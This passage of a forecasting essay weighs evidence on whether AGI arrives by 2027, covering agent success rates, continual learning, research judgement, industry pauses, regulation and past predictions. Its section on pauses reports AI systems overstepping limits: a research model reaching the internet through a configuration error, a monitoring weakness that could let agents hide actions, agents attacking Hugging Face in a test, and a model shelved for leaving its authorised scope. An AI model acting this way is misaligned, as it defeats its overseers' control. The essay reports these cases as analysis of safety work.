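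The dispute is mainly about growth. Naam read OpenAI's September figures as roughly flat, and growth that slow would mean the gap is widening. But OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports large gains. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

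Both can be true. Fitting METR's kind of curve to those four success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, gives these horizons:

| Horizon on OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% row is sensitive to small changes in the data. If success on the longer tasks had been 15% in March instead of 13%, the March horizon would be about 6 minutes and the growth would be almost threefold. Still, the October value agrees with Naam's, and the general pattern makes sense. Agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, so length now explains less about which tasks fail. A five-minute job can fail because the request was unclear or because nobody wrote down how an internal tool works, and being able to work for longer doesn't help much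 with either problem.

Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. How easily work can be checked can't fully explain these differences, because code is usually easier to check than an analysis, yet the lowest rate is for code. Large systems that many people have modified over the years probably pose difficulties for agents that clean benchmark problems don't.

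OpenAI itself warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In October each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. A change in the kind of tasks delegated could bias the trend in either direction. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they will choose more suitable tasks, which raises the success rate, but as they come to trust agents more, they will also hand over harder and vaguer jobs, which lowers it. If the second effect is larger, the slow growth Naam describes is partly due to researchers delegating harder tasks.

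Every definition of AGI that includes ordinary office work requires this ability. Companies can partly make up for its absence by writing clearer instructions, recording unwritten shared knowledge, and giving agents better access to internal systems. This work is slow, and every employer has to do it separately, but an AI company can do it for its own research first.

The odds of success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks rose 2.9-fold in seven months, and the odds on the longer ones rose 3.6-fold. If both kept rising at the same rate, agents would complete a little over 80% of each by October 2027. That would greatly change how an AI company works, but about one in six day-long tasks would still be unfinished, and the projection doesn't cover projects that last for months. A year therefore looks long enough for AI to become a dependable assistant on messy work, but probably too short for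 it to replace the person it assists.

### Learning on the job

A model's parameters don't change while people use it. A new employee is often less useful than a good model in the first week, but after six months the employee knows which reports the boss reads and which supplier always delivers late. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from a book about the AI industry, compares today's models to a consultant you can hire only once. Each consultant can read what earlier ones left behind, does a limited amount of work, and is then replaced by a new one.

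In a 2025 essay, Patel made this his main argument against short timelines. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a line of students. Each student makes one attempt and leaves, and the teacher writes notes for the next. Nobody learns to play that way, however good the notes are. He estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

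Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, listed similar unsolved problems in an April 2026 interview: continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Memory is listed separately from continual learning because models lose track of information even within one long conversation. Hassabis has nevertheless moved his date for AGI closer, to 2028 or 2029. He seems to expect normal research to solve these problems within a few years, but not by the end of 2027.

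Companies currently have two substitutes. One is to give the model the experience as notes or as a long record of past work. At Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100 tokens a minute, a year of full-time human thought is about 12 million tokens. A model that can process a million tokens at once could hold a month of that, so the notes would have to compress the year about twelvefold and keep the right parts. Good notes can help a lot within one task, as GPT-5.6 Sol's gains on ARC-AGI-3 showed. They work less well for skills that people can't put into words, such as playing the saxophone in Patel's example.

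The other substitute is to release new models often. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. If a company trains each release on what went wrong with the last, the models as a group learn from experience every two or three months. But this doesn't help much with private knowledge. A hospital's purchasing department, for example, won't want details of its supplier disputes in a model that its competitors and suppliers also use.

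The more direct solution is the test-time learning that Nesov described. A company could, for example, briefly train a copy of the model on a customer's own work and use that copy from then on. But a few weeks of work provide far less data than pretraining, and training hard on a small amount of data tends to damage skills the model already had. The model also needs some signal about which of its actions were good, and most office work provides that late or not at all. And if every customer's copy changes daily, the company's pre-release safety tests no longer cover the systems in use.

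Nesov thought two years might be enough to get some form of this working, and those two years end in 2027. Nothing published suggests that a company has done it at the level of a human employee, although a company that had might well keep it secret.

Whether the gap blocks AGI depends on the definition. An AI company's research leaves an unusually complete written record, including code, experiment logs and internal discussions, and the company can train on all of it without asking anyone's permission. A SAR could therefore probably manage with notes and frequent retraining. A TED-AI would have to learn thousands of jobs whose important details nobody has recorded, though its definition allows three months of preparation, which would help.

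Zvi includes Patel among the people who shortened their timelines after METR's November report. Patel now uses a comparison with mathematics to argue that AI can take over AI research, and this argument doesn't require a model that learns a job as people do. Someone could accept it and still believe everything in the 2025 essay about office work, provided they expected an automated research team to need more than a few months to solve continual learning.

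### Research judgement

A SAR probably doesn't need on-the-job learning, but it does need judgement about research, because no human colleague will choose its questions or reject its bad results. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested this judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they are useful evidence about where agents fail because the researchers had studied the same questions themselves.

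METR's November test showed a similar weakness. METR, which designs evaluations of AI, asked models to design new ones, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

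An earlier METR experiment compared how much AI models and people could improve on the NanoGPT speedrun for a given budget. In the speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed, so $10,000 of human work buys about 4%. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

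The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas could go into the project, though many weren't very original. That sounds like the work of a competent junior colleague. The human contributors told METR that most of their own time went into ideas that failed, so even people with good judgement in this field are wrong most of the time. The AI's ideas also came from models older than Astra.

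OpenAI's staff describe the same limits in daily work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents took on more work at every stage of research between January and August, but that high-level planning remained rare. In November, some researchers told OpenAI that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", which people must review closely before using more computing power on it. The researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's pretraining said that all the central ideas behind the model came from people.

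Their answers about GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later, were different. Infobae reports that the pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited it with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The teams responsible for later training and safety monitoring still credited every idea to people. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. A few interviews about one model are thin evidence, but they suggest that the exact ability a SAR needs has started to appear.

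Of 28 OpenAI researchers, 27 would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer who has a model from 2024. This result is weaker than it sounds, because an engineer mostly carries out other people's research plans. It shows that the models are good at engineering, which Kirgis and colleagues had already found.

An AI company could try to make up for an AI's poor judgement by running more experiments. Suppose one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works, compared with one in 50 of an AI's (both figures are invented). The AI then needs five times as many experiments for each success. If an experiment costs $20, as a small test might, the extra cost is $800 per success, which the company can easily afford. If an experiment costs $1 million, because the idea shows its value only in a large model, the extra cost is $40 million, and the extra experiments also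 use up chips that the company can't replace quickly. Running more experiments can therefore replace judgement when experiments are cheap, but companies depend on the expensive ones to decide what their next big model will look like.

Judgement matters more as automation advances. OpenAI said in September that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main limit on progress. The change between Astra and 6.2 makes it plausible that AI judgement will be good enough by the end of 2027. But it was well below the standard of human researchers in both the July and November tests, and nobody has a trend line for it comparable to METR's for software. Of the gaps considered here, this one adds the most uncertainty to the date of a SAR.

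### Whether language models are the wrong starting point

Some critics think these gaps have a common cause that more training won't remove. According to the French outlet Alliancy, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was still arguing in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system needs an internal model of how the world behaves so that it can predict the results of its actions, and that learning to predict text doesn't provide one.

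The results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the broadest version of LeCun's objection. In one game, Astra wrote programs on the spot to predict the patrols and corrected them from experience. These programs amounted to a model of a small world. A kitchen or a hospital ward is much harder to model this way, because the rules are vaguer and nobody can write them all down. The objection therefore seems much stronger for robots than for desk work, and most of the definitions of AGI used in forecasts for 2027 require only desk work.

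Marcus, however, concludes from examples like this one that much of the recent progress came from what he calls symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, formal checkers and harnesses, and only some of it from larger models. He sees that as support for his long-held view that neural networks need such tools to reason reliably. He may be right about the cause, but relying on tools does little to delay AGI, because the definitions are based on what a system can do, including what it can do only with a code interpreter.

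His stronger point is that such tools work best where a problem has a formal answer. He therefore expected the methods behind Mythos to do well in coding and mathematics, and the proofs published later in 2026 fit that expectation. He also warned against assuming that exponential growth will continue, since a baby who doubles in weight in four months doesn't keep doing so until college. That warning is fair for the 400 hours in the table above, but we can't tell from it when the growth will stop, and METR found no slowdown on checkable tasks in the six months after he wrote.

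If LeCun is right that AGI needs a new design, ordinary progress won't produce it by the end of 2027. But a SAR might not need the new design itself, because AI research takes place almost entirely on computers. To produce AGI in time, it would have to arrive early in the year, find the design human researchers have been missing, and train a large model with it before December.

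## Pauses, unreleased models and the gap between building AGI and announcing it

A schedule that tight leaves little room for a deliberate slowdown, and most forecasts for 2027 assume that nobody will attempt one. Lifland and colleagues make this assumption but hope it is wrong. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a SAR safe. In 2026, AI companies stopped some of their work for days or weeks at a time.

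### What the companies stopped

| Company | What it stopped or held back | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
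| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Reported on 30 November |

OpenAI's August pause followed a July cybersecurity test in which its agents attacked the AI-hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason, early evidence that the coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. The pause covered only part of the company's research, and OpenAI later said that some work resumed under stronger controls while the rest waited. Anthropic's pause, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), was also partial, affecting the riskier of the simulated settings in which models practise.

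The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Frontier training now runs on stored web pages with no live internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared in October.

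Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 18 November, less than seven weeks after the start of the month in which GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

### How far a few weeks move the date

OpenAI's two timed pauses add up to 25 days. If all its research had stopped, its AGI date would have slipped by 25 days, and the real delay was probably shorter. But work outside the paused runs was disrupted too. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman says the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

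The new safeguards may cause as much delay as the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. If that applied to all of a company's computing, the same chips would do a sixth less useful work. With compute growing 3.55-fold a year, the company would need about seven and a half weeks of growth to make up the loss.

Anthropic's delay matters more for 2027 because it affects a whole new model. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company will extend the delay if its safety work isn't good enough by January. Nesov allowed about six months for pretraining and RLVR together. On that schedule, a model started in mid-November would be finished in mid-May, and a successor started then would be finished in mid-November 2027. Starting in January would push these dates to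 July 2027 and January 2028, so the successor would miss 2027. But companies overlap these stages and keep improving older models, so such a delay would rarely set them back a full generation. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are due to follow. That could slow its other research for longer than the delay lasts.

Suppose AGI has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of arriving in the 56 weeks between the start of December 2026 and the end of 2027. A six-week delay at every leading company would remove the last six weeks of that period. The chance would fall to about 18% if it is spread evenly across the weeks, or about 16% if it starts near zero and rises steadily, as it might when progress is accelerating. A full year's delay would leave less than 2% in either case and move all six of the AI Futures Project's SAR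 dates, including the February one, out of 2027.

These figures hold only if everyone slows down together. If the leading company stops for six months and a rival two months behind carries on, the first AGI arrives only two months later than it otherwise would.

### What Amodei wants

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he called on the industry to slow capability gains whenever safeguards can't keep up. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment, security and testing. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries.

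Altman agreed and also promised to let evaluators in. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward". The Indian Express lists Jensen Huang and President Trump among those who disagreed. Trump has argued that rules should be lighter because China could catch up.

The companies that support slowing down may also gain from it. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, points out that new models cost billions to train and that most business customers don't use the best ones already on sale. A slower race would let AI companies earn more from the models they already have. This possible gain is a reason to check their promises to slow down, though it also makes those promises easier to keep.

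Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, set out rules for a US law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists them:

- Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators would work inside companies with the access that employees have.
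- A powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic will start with a 14-day waiting period, which it may lengthen.

When a new model is only slightly better than the old one, a waiting period delays research by much less than its full length, because the company can keep using the old model. Suppose research runs at twice its historical pace with the old model and would run at 2.2 times that historical pace with the new one. Waiting 75 days then delays progress by 75 × (1 − 2/2.2), or about 7 days. If the new model would raise the pace to 8 times, the delay is 75 × (1 − 2/8), or 56 days. Both new paces are invented. The rule therefore causes little delay in ordinary times and a lot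 in the rapid feedback loop that the fastest forecasts need. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the same increase to 8 times would be delayed by only ten or eleven days' worth of progress.

OpenAI published a different plan on the same day, calling for AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would measure the thresholds partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

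Limiting perplexity would do little to slow the first route to AGI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still improve its models greatly through RLVR and test-time compute. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. It gives governments no specific role, although OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

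### What governments have done

The US government has relied mainly on promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls and outside auditors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed such initiatives but objected that a single company breaking its promises could put the public at risk.

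Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go much further with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Amodei supports three narrower bills as part of his case for restraining China while American companies slow down. He wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to data centres outside the country. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also backs the three bills, based on what he knows of them.

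How long the United States could slow down alone depends partly on how much Chinese companies learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already shown to work. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies would have nobody to follow once they caught up. On these figures, that would take 6 to 14 months, so the United States might be able to add one year without China's agreement, but probably not two.

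A partial slowdown would use up the lead more gradually, and according to ChinaTalk, the United States could probably keep it. ChinaTalk also distinguishes restrictions on chips or automated research from longer safety tests before release, which don't slow the growth of capability. By that standard, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed customers' access to the model but did little to delay AGI.

### When AGI exists, when outsiders know and when people use it

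A company can have a powerful model for months before the public sees it. METR's November assessment included three unreleased models. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October, at about the time its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

The interval between training and release varies a lot. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Developers may release a model sooner because of competition or later because of safety problems. Anthropic has even delayed full internal use of one frontier model, so a finished model may not start speeding up research immediately.

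Outsiders sometimes examine models before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Evaluators working inside companies could make such access routine, but thezvi reports that they are getting less access than employees because companies want to protect trade secrets.

Checking a claim of AGI would also take time. Mathematicians could confirm the Riemann proof within a day because a program checks every step, but that confirmed only the proof. The Claude version behind the proof had been at work for about six weeks by then, and outsiders still can't test it. No program can certify that a system matches experts in thousands of jobs. METR took 12 weeks from starting work at Anthropic to publishing its answer to a much narrower question, and readers still can't see most of its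 best evidence.

Wide use depends on chips as well as permission. Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million copies of an ordinary model, and its first AGI needs 50 times as much computation per copy (both figures are invented). The company could run 20,000 copies of the AGI. If each copy worked at human speed day and night, it would work 168 hours a week instead of a person's 40, so together the copies would do the work of 84,000 people. That is equivalent to about one in 2,000 of the roughly 170 million workers in the United States.

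If the cost of running the system then falls tenfold a year, the same chips will do the work of about one American worker in 20 after two years. The table applies this to an AGI that a company finishes on 1 October 2027:

| Event | Date | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AGI exists inside the company | 1 October 2027 | Invented |
| Outside evaluators publish their findings | Late December 2027 | They start at once and take 12 weeks |
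| The public can use it | May 2028 | Release takes as long as GPT-4's did |
| It could do 5% of American work | October 2029 | Computing cost falls tenfold a year |

Someone who predicted AGI by the end of 2027 would be right about this system, though most people wouldn't have used it for another five months. They would lose a bet that required public access by that date. If the evaluators had started two weeks later, or the company had redacted their main evidence, outsiders might not know by New Year's Day whether the prediction was right.

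Prices already limit access to the strongest models. According to SemiAnalysis figures quoted in thezvi's *AI #197*, Anthropic's $200-a-month plan includes up to $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 at the prices developers pay, but only $2,460 worth of the more expensive Fable 5.2. A company with 20,000 copies of an AGI might not sell access at first. The copies would add little to the national workforce but would make an enormous research department, so the company would have good reason to keep them working on the next model.

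Customers also take time to change how they work. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a survey in which 88% of organisations used AI for at least one business function in 2025, while agent use stayed below 10% in almost every function. By August that year, generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours. Those figures predate the models of 2026, and an AGI could help connect itself to a company's systems. But managers would still have to decide what it may see, what it may do without approval and who is responsible for its mistakes.

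A pause could bring AI into wide use sooner. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models instead of improving them. Customers would get many more copies of existing models, but the first AGI would arrive later.

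## What has been predicted, and how it turned out

A company can decide for itself whether a forecast about its unreleased system has come true. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* reports that in August 2026 Sam Altman told TIME he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system that it would call AGI. OpenAI itself would judge whether the system met the definition in its charter.

On 1 December, with 30 days left, Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He added that by the end of 2027, what people expect AI to do would have "totally changed". It's hard to imagine a result that would prove either statement wrong. The forecasts in this table at least have deadlines:

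| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years | January 2027 to January 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Apparently missed |
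| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | End of June 2027, read generously | Open |
| Altman, August 2026 | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | End of 2026 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Open |
| Alex Turner, October 2026 | Superintelligence possibly in 12 to 18 months | October 2027 to April 2028 | Open |
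| Shane Legg, about the end of November 2026 | 65% chance of AGI by 2028 | End of 2027 or end of 2028 | Open |

The Free Press Journal (2026) reports Hassabis's forecast and Amodei's from January 2025, and NDTV reports the forecast by Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Only two of the eight deadlines have passed, and both were for predictions about code, so it is too early to judge the forecasters' accuracy on AGI.

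In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research concluded that Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code hadn't come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges, so Amodei was right about the direction but too early. Greenblatt also thought the prediction was a poor one to test. In late 2025, AI probably wrote most of Anthropic's committed code, but staff reported working only 20% to 40% faster.

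Some people think AGI has already arrived. Brockman ended his September briefing on GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but he left users to decide whether the model qualified. Two weeks later, Legg called such claims premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

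### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Anthropic published its forecast in March 2025, with its recommendations for the US government's AI action plan. The company wrote in a blog post that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", but in the document it sent to the government, it wrote only that they "could emerge as soon as" that period. Amodei had written in an earlier essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

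Greenblatt took the forecast to mean a chance of about 50%. He proposed calling it clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of the three kinds of work in his definition (AI research, remote scientific work and remote office jobs). Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark were the only people at Anthropic he knew of who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later.

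A forecast for 2027 is hard to test in 2026, so Greenblatt worked out what should happen earlier if Anthropic's forecast is right. He compressed the timeline of *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. By his estimate, the scenario took 27 months to get from the AI of October 2025 to powerful AI. Anthropic's forecast allowed 17, so he shortened each stage to about 60% of its original length, which put powerful AI in March 2027.

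The table compares that schedule with two kinds of evidence from 2026. The reported speeds are what Anthropic's staff said about their own productivity. The estimated task lengths are half of METR's 50% time horizons for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, because Greenblatt guessed that AI could handle tasks only half as long on real engineering work inside a company.

| 2026 | Engineers' speed, schedule | Speed reported by staff | Task length, schedule | Task length, estimated |
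|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.8 times | 2 times (February) | 1 day | 6 hours |
| June | Almost 3 times | 4 times (spring) | 2 weeks | At least 8 hours |
| September | 5 times | 12 times (October) | Many months | About 20 hours |

Anthropic's staff say the company is ahead of the schedule, but measured by task length it is far behind. If "many months" means three, or about 520 working hours, Astra's task length of 20 hours would have to grow 26-fold, which takes 4.7 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach the September milestone 17 months late, in early 2028. The schedule allows another six months to get to powerful AI, which would then arrive in the second half of 2028.

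Staff exaggeration probably explains part of the mismatch. But AI can also make engineers much faster without completing long tasks itself, if the engineers split their work into short tasks and check the results.

Under the schedule, AI fully automates research engineering in December 2026. No public evidence suggests that this has happened. METR found that AI at Anthropic still helps mostly by working alongside people. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* (2026) reports that the company's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August, but that people still set the priorities and judged the results.

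Amodei also gives examples of what powerful AI could do, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which *AI #196* celebrates, meets the first example, but nothing comparable has happened with novels.

### How Greenblatt's doubts have held up

Greenblatt gave the forecast only a 6% chance, mainly because it required far faster progress than any trend he knew. For AI to go from one-day tasks in March to two-week tasks in June, the length of the tasks it can do would have to double about every 27 days. He expected it to double every five and a half months.

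He also thought METR's tasks were easier than those inside AI companies. OpenAI's data have since supported this view. The 50% horizon on its researchers' real tasks is about two hours, which is short of even the March milestone.

His other doubts are still untested. He expected the last few skills needed to automate engineering to be hard for AI to learn, and noted that AI often takes more than a year to go from beating good professionals to beating all of them. He also thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after engineering was automated. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 below 50%, even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026.

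Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was too cautious. He expected AI to make engineers about 1.75 times as fast by the end of the year and to complete tasks that take people nearly a day. The trend he extrapolated implied a METR time horizon of 16 hours by then, and Mythos Preview reached at least that by May. A reader of the Redwood Research post had argued that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.45 months, which was much closer than Greenblatt's estimate to METR's later figure of 3.6 months.

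He had also written that if progress in 2026 was faster than he expected but slower than the schedule, he would shorten his forecast and Anthropic should lengthen its own. Judged by METR's task lengths, that is roughly what happened, which supports short timelines in general but makes early 2027 less likely.

If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July, that will be weak evidence about who forecasts better, because even Anthropic's forecast gave that outcome a 50% chance. Someone who had trusted Anthropic's 50% and Greenblatt's 6% equally would then give Greenblatt's view a weight of 0.94/(0.94 + 0.50), or 65%. If powerful AI does arrive by then, the evidence will be stronger, and the same person would give Anthropic's view a weight of 0.50/(0.50 + 0.06), or 89%.

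### Forecasts that were too slow

The speed of AI research surprised forecasters even more than the length of tasks AI could complete did. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's figures imply a factor of about 1.7, so the added speed was two to five times what he expected. The AI Futures Project's model had given such an acceleration a chance of less than 4%. But if the overall pace is only 1.3, the bottom of METR's plausible range, AI's share comes to about 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's forecast.

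Greenblatt's post helps show how surprising this was. He estimated that engineers working ten times as fast would make AI progress only about 70% faster, which is an acceleration of 1.7. He gave about a 15% chance that engineering would speed up more than tenfold by the end of 2026. A smaller engineering speedup may have been enough, because AI now also helps with other parts of research.

One of his readers checked the 6% with a rule of thumb, Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates that a trend that has held for n years has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of holding for another. METR's trend had held for six years, which gives 7/8 for one more year and (7/8)^2, or 77%, for two. That leaves a 23% chance of a break. If half of all breaks are upwards, the chance of unexpectedly fast progress is 11% or 12%, and powerful AI would need an exceptionally large upward break. Growth was faster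 than the six-year trend, but not nearly fast enough to meet the schedule. Another reader's prediction that progress would level off by the end of 2025 was much less accurate.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for METR's time horizon was clearly too low. The author had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. By summer, the author thought this prediction had obviously failed too, but on closer inspection the result was more ambiguous. Time horizon forecasts are easier to check because anyone can compare them with the measured number, at least until the test runs out of hard tasks.

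### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it describes events month by month. In late 2025, Greenblatt thought events were about four months behind the scenario. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to 70–90%.

These grades translate into dates. The scenario reaches superhuman coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication, and by Greenblatt's reading it reaches powerful AI in September 2027, after 29 months. Dividing those periods by the pace gives:

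| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Superhuman coding | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | March 2028 | December 2028 |
| 70% | January 2028 | September 2028 |
| 90% | May 2027 | December 2027 |

Powerful AI arrives by the end of 2027 only at the very top of the August range. But an average over the whole period may understate the current pace. If the true grade was 65% after 12 months and 80% after 16, progress amounted to 7.8 months of the scenario in the first year and five more in the next four months. The later pace was then 125% of the scenario's. This calculation is only suggestive, because the group may have graded more generously the second time.

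METR's report came out after the August grade. Zvi notes that the speedup it found is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. So one important part of the scenario is now ahead of schedule, but by Naam's calculations, AI's performance on real tasks at OpenAI and Google is far behind.

### A forecast that stands still

For 15 years, Legg has held nearly the same forecast, a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He published it on his blog in late 2011, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, and still gave 50% in October 2023. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports that he repeated it in March 2024 but warned that practical use of AGI was "decades away". In September 2026, he said he was still comfortable with it. *Гипотеза Римана* reports that he has since raised it to 65%.

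If a forecaster keeps the same probability and deadline, the yearly chance of AGI implied by the forecast rises each year because less time remains. The last column shows the yearly chance implied by Legg's figures, assuming it is constant over the remaining years and his deadline is the end of 2028.

| Forecast made | Chance by the deadline | Years left | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
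| Late 2011 | 50% | 17 | 4% |
| October 2023 | 50% | 5.2 | 13% |
| September 2026 | 50% | 2.3 | 26% |
| About the end of November 2026 | 65% | 2.1 | 40% |

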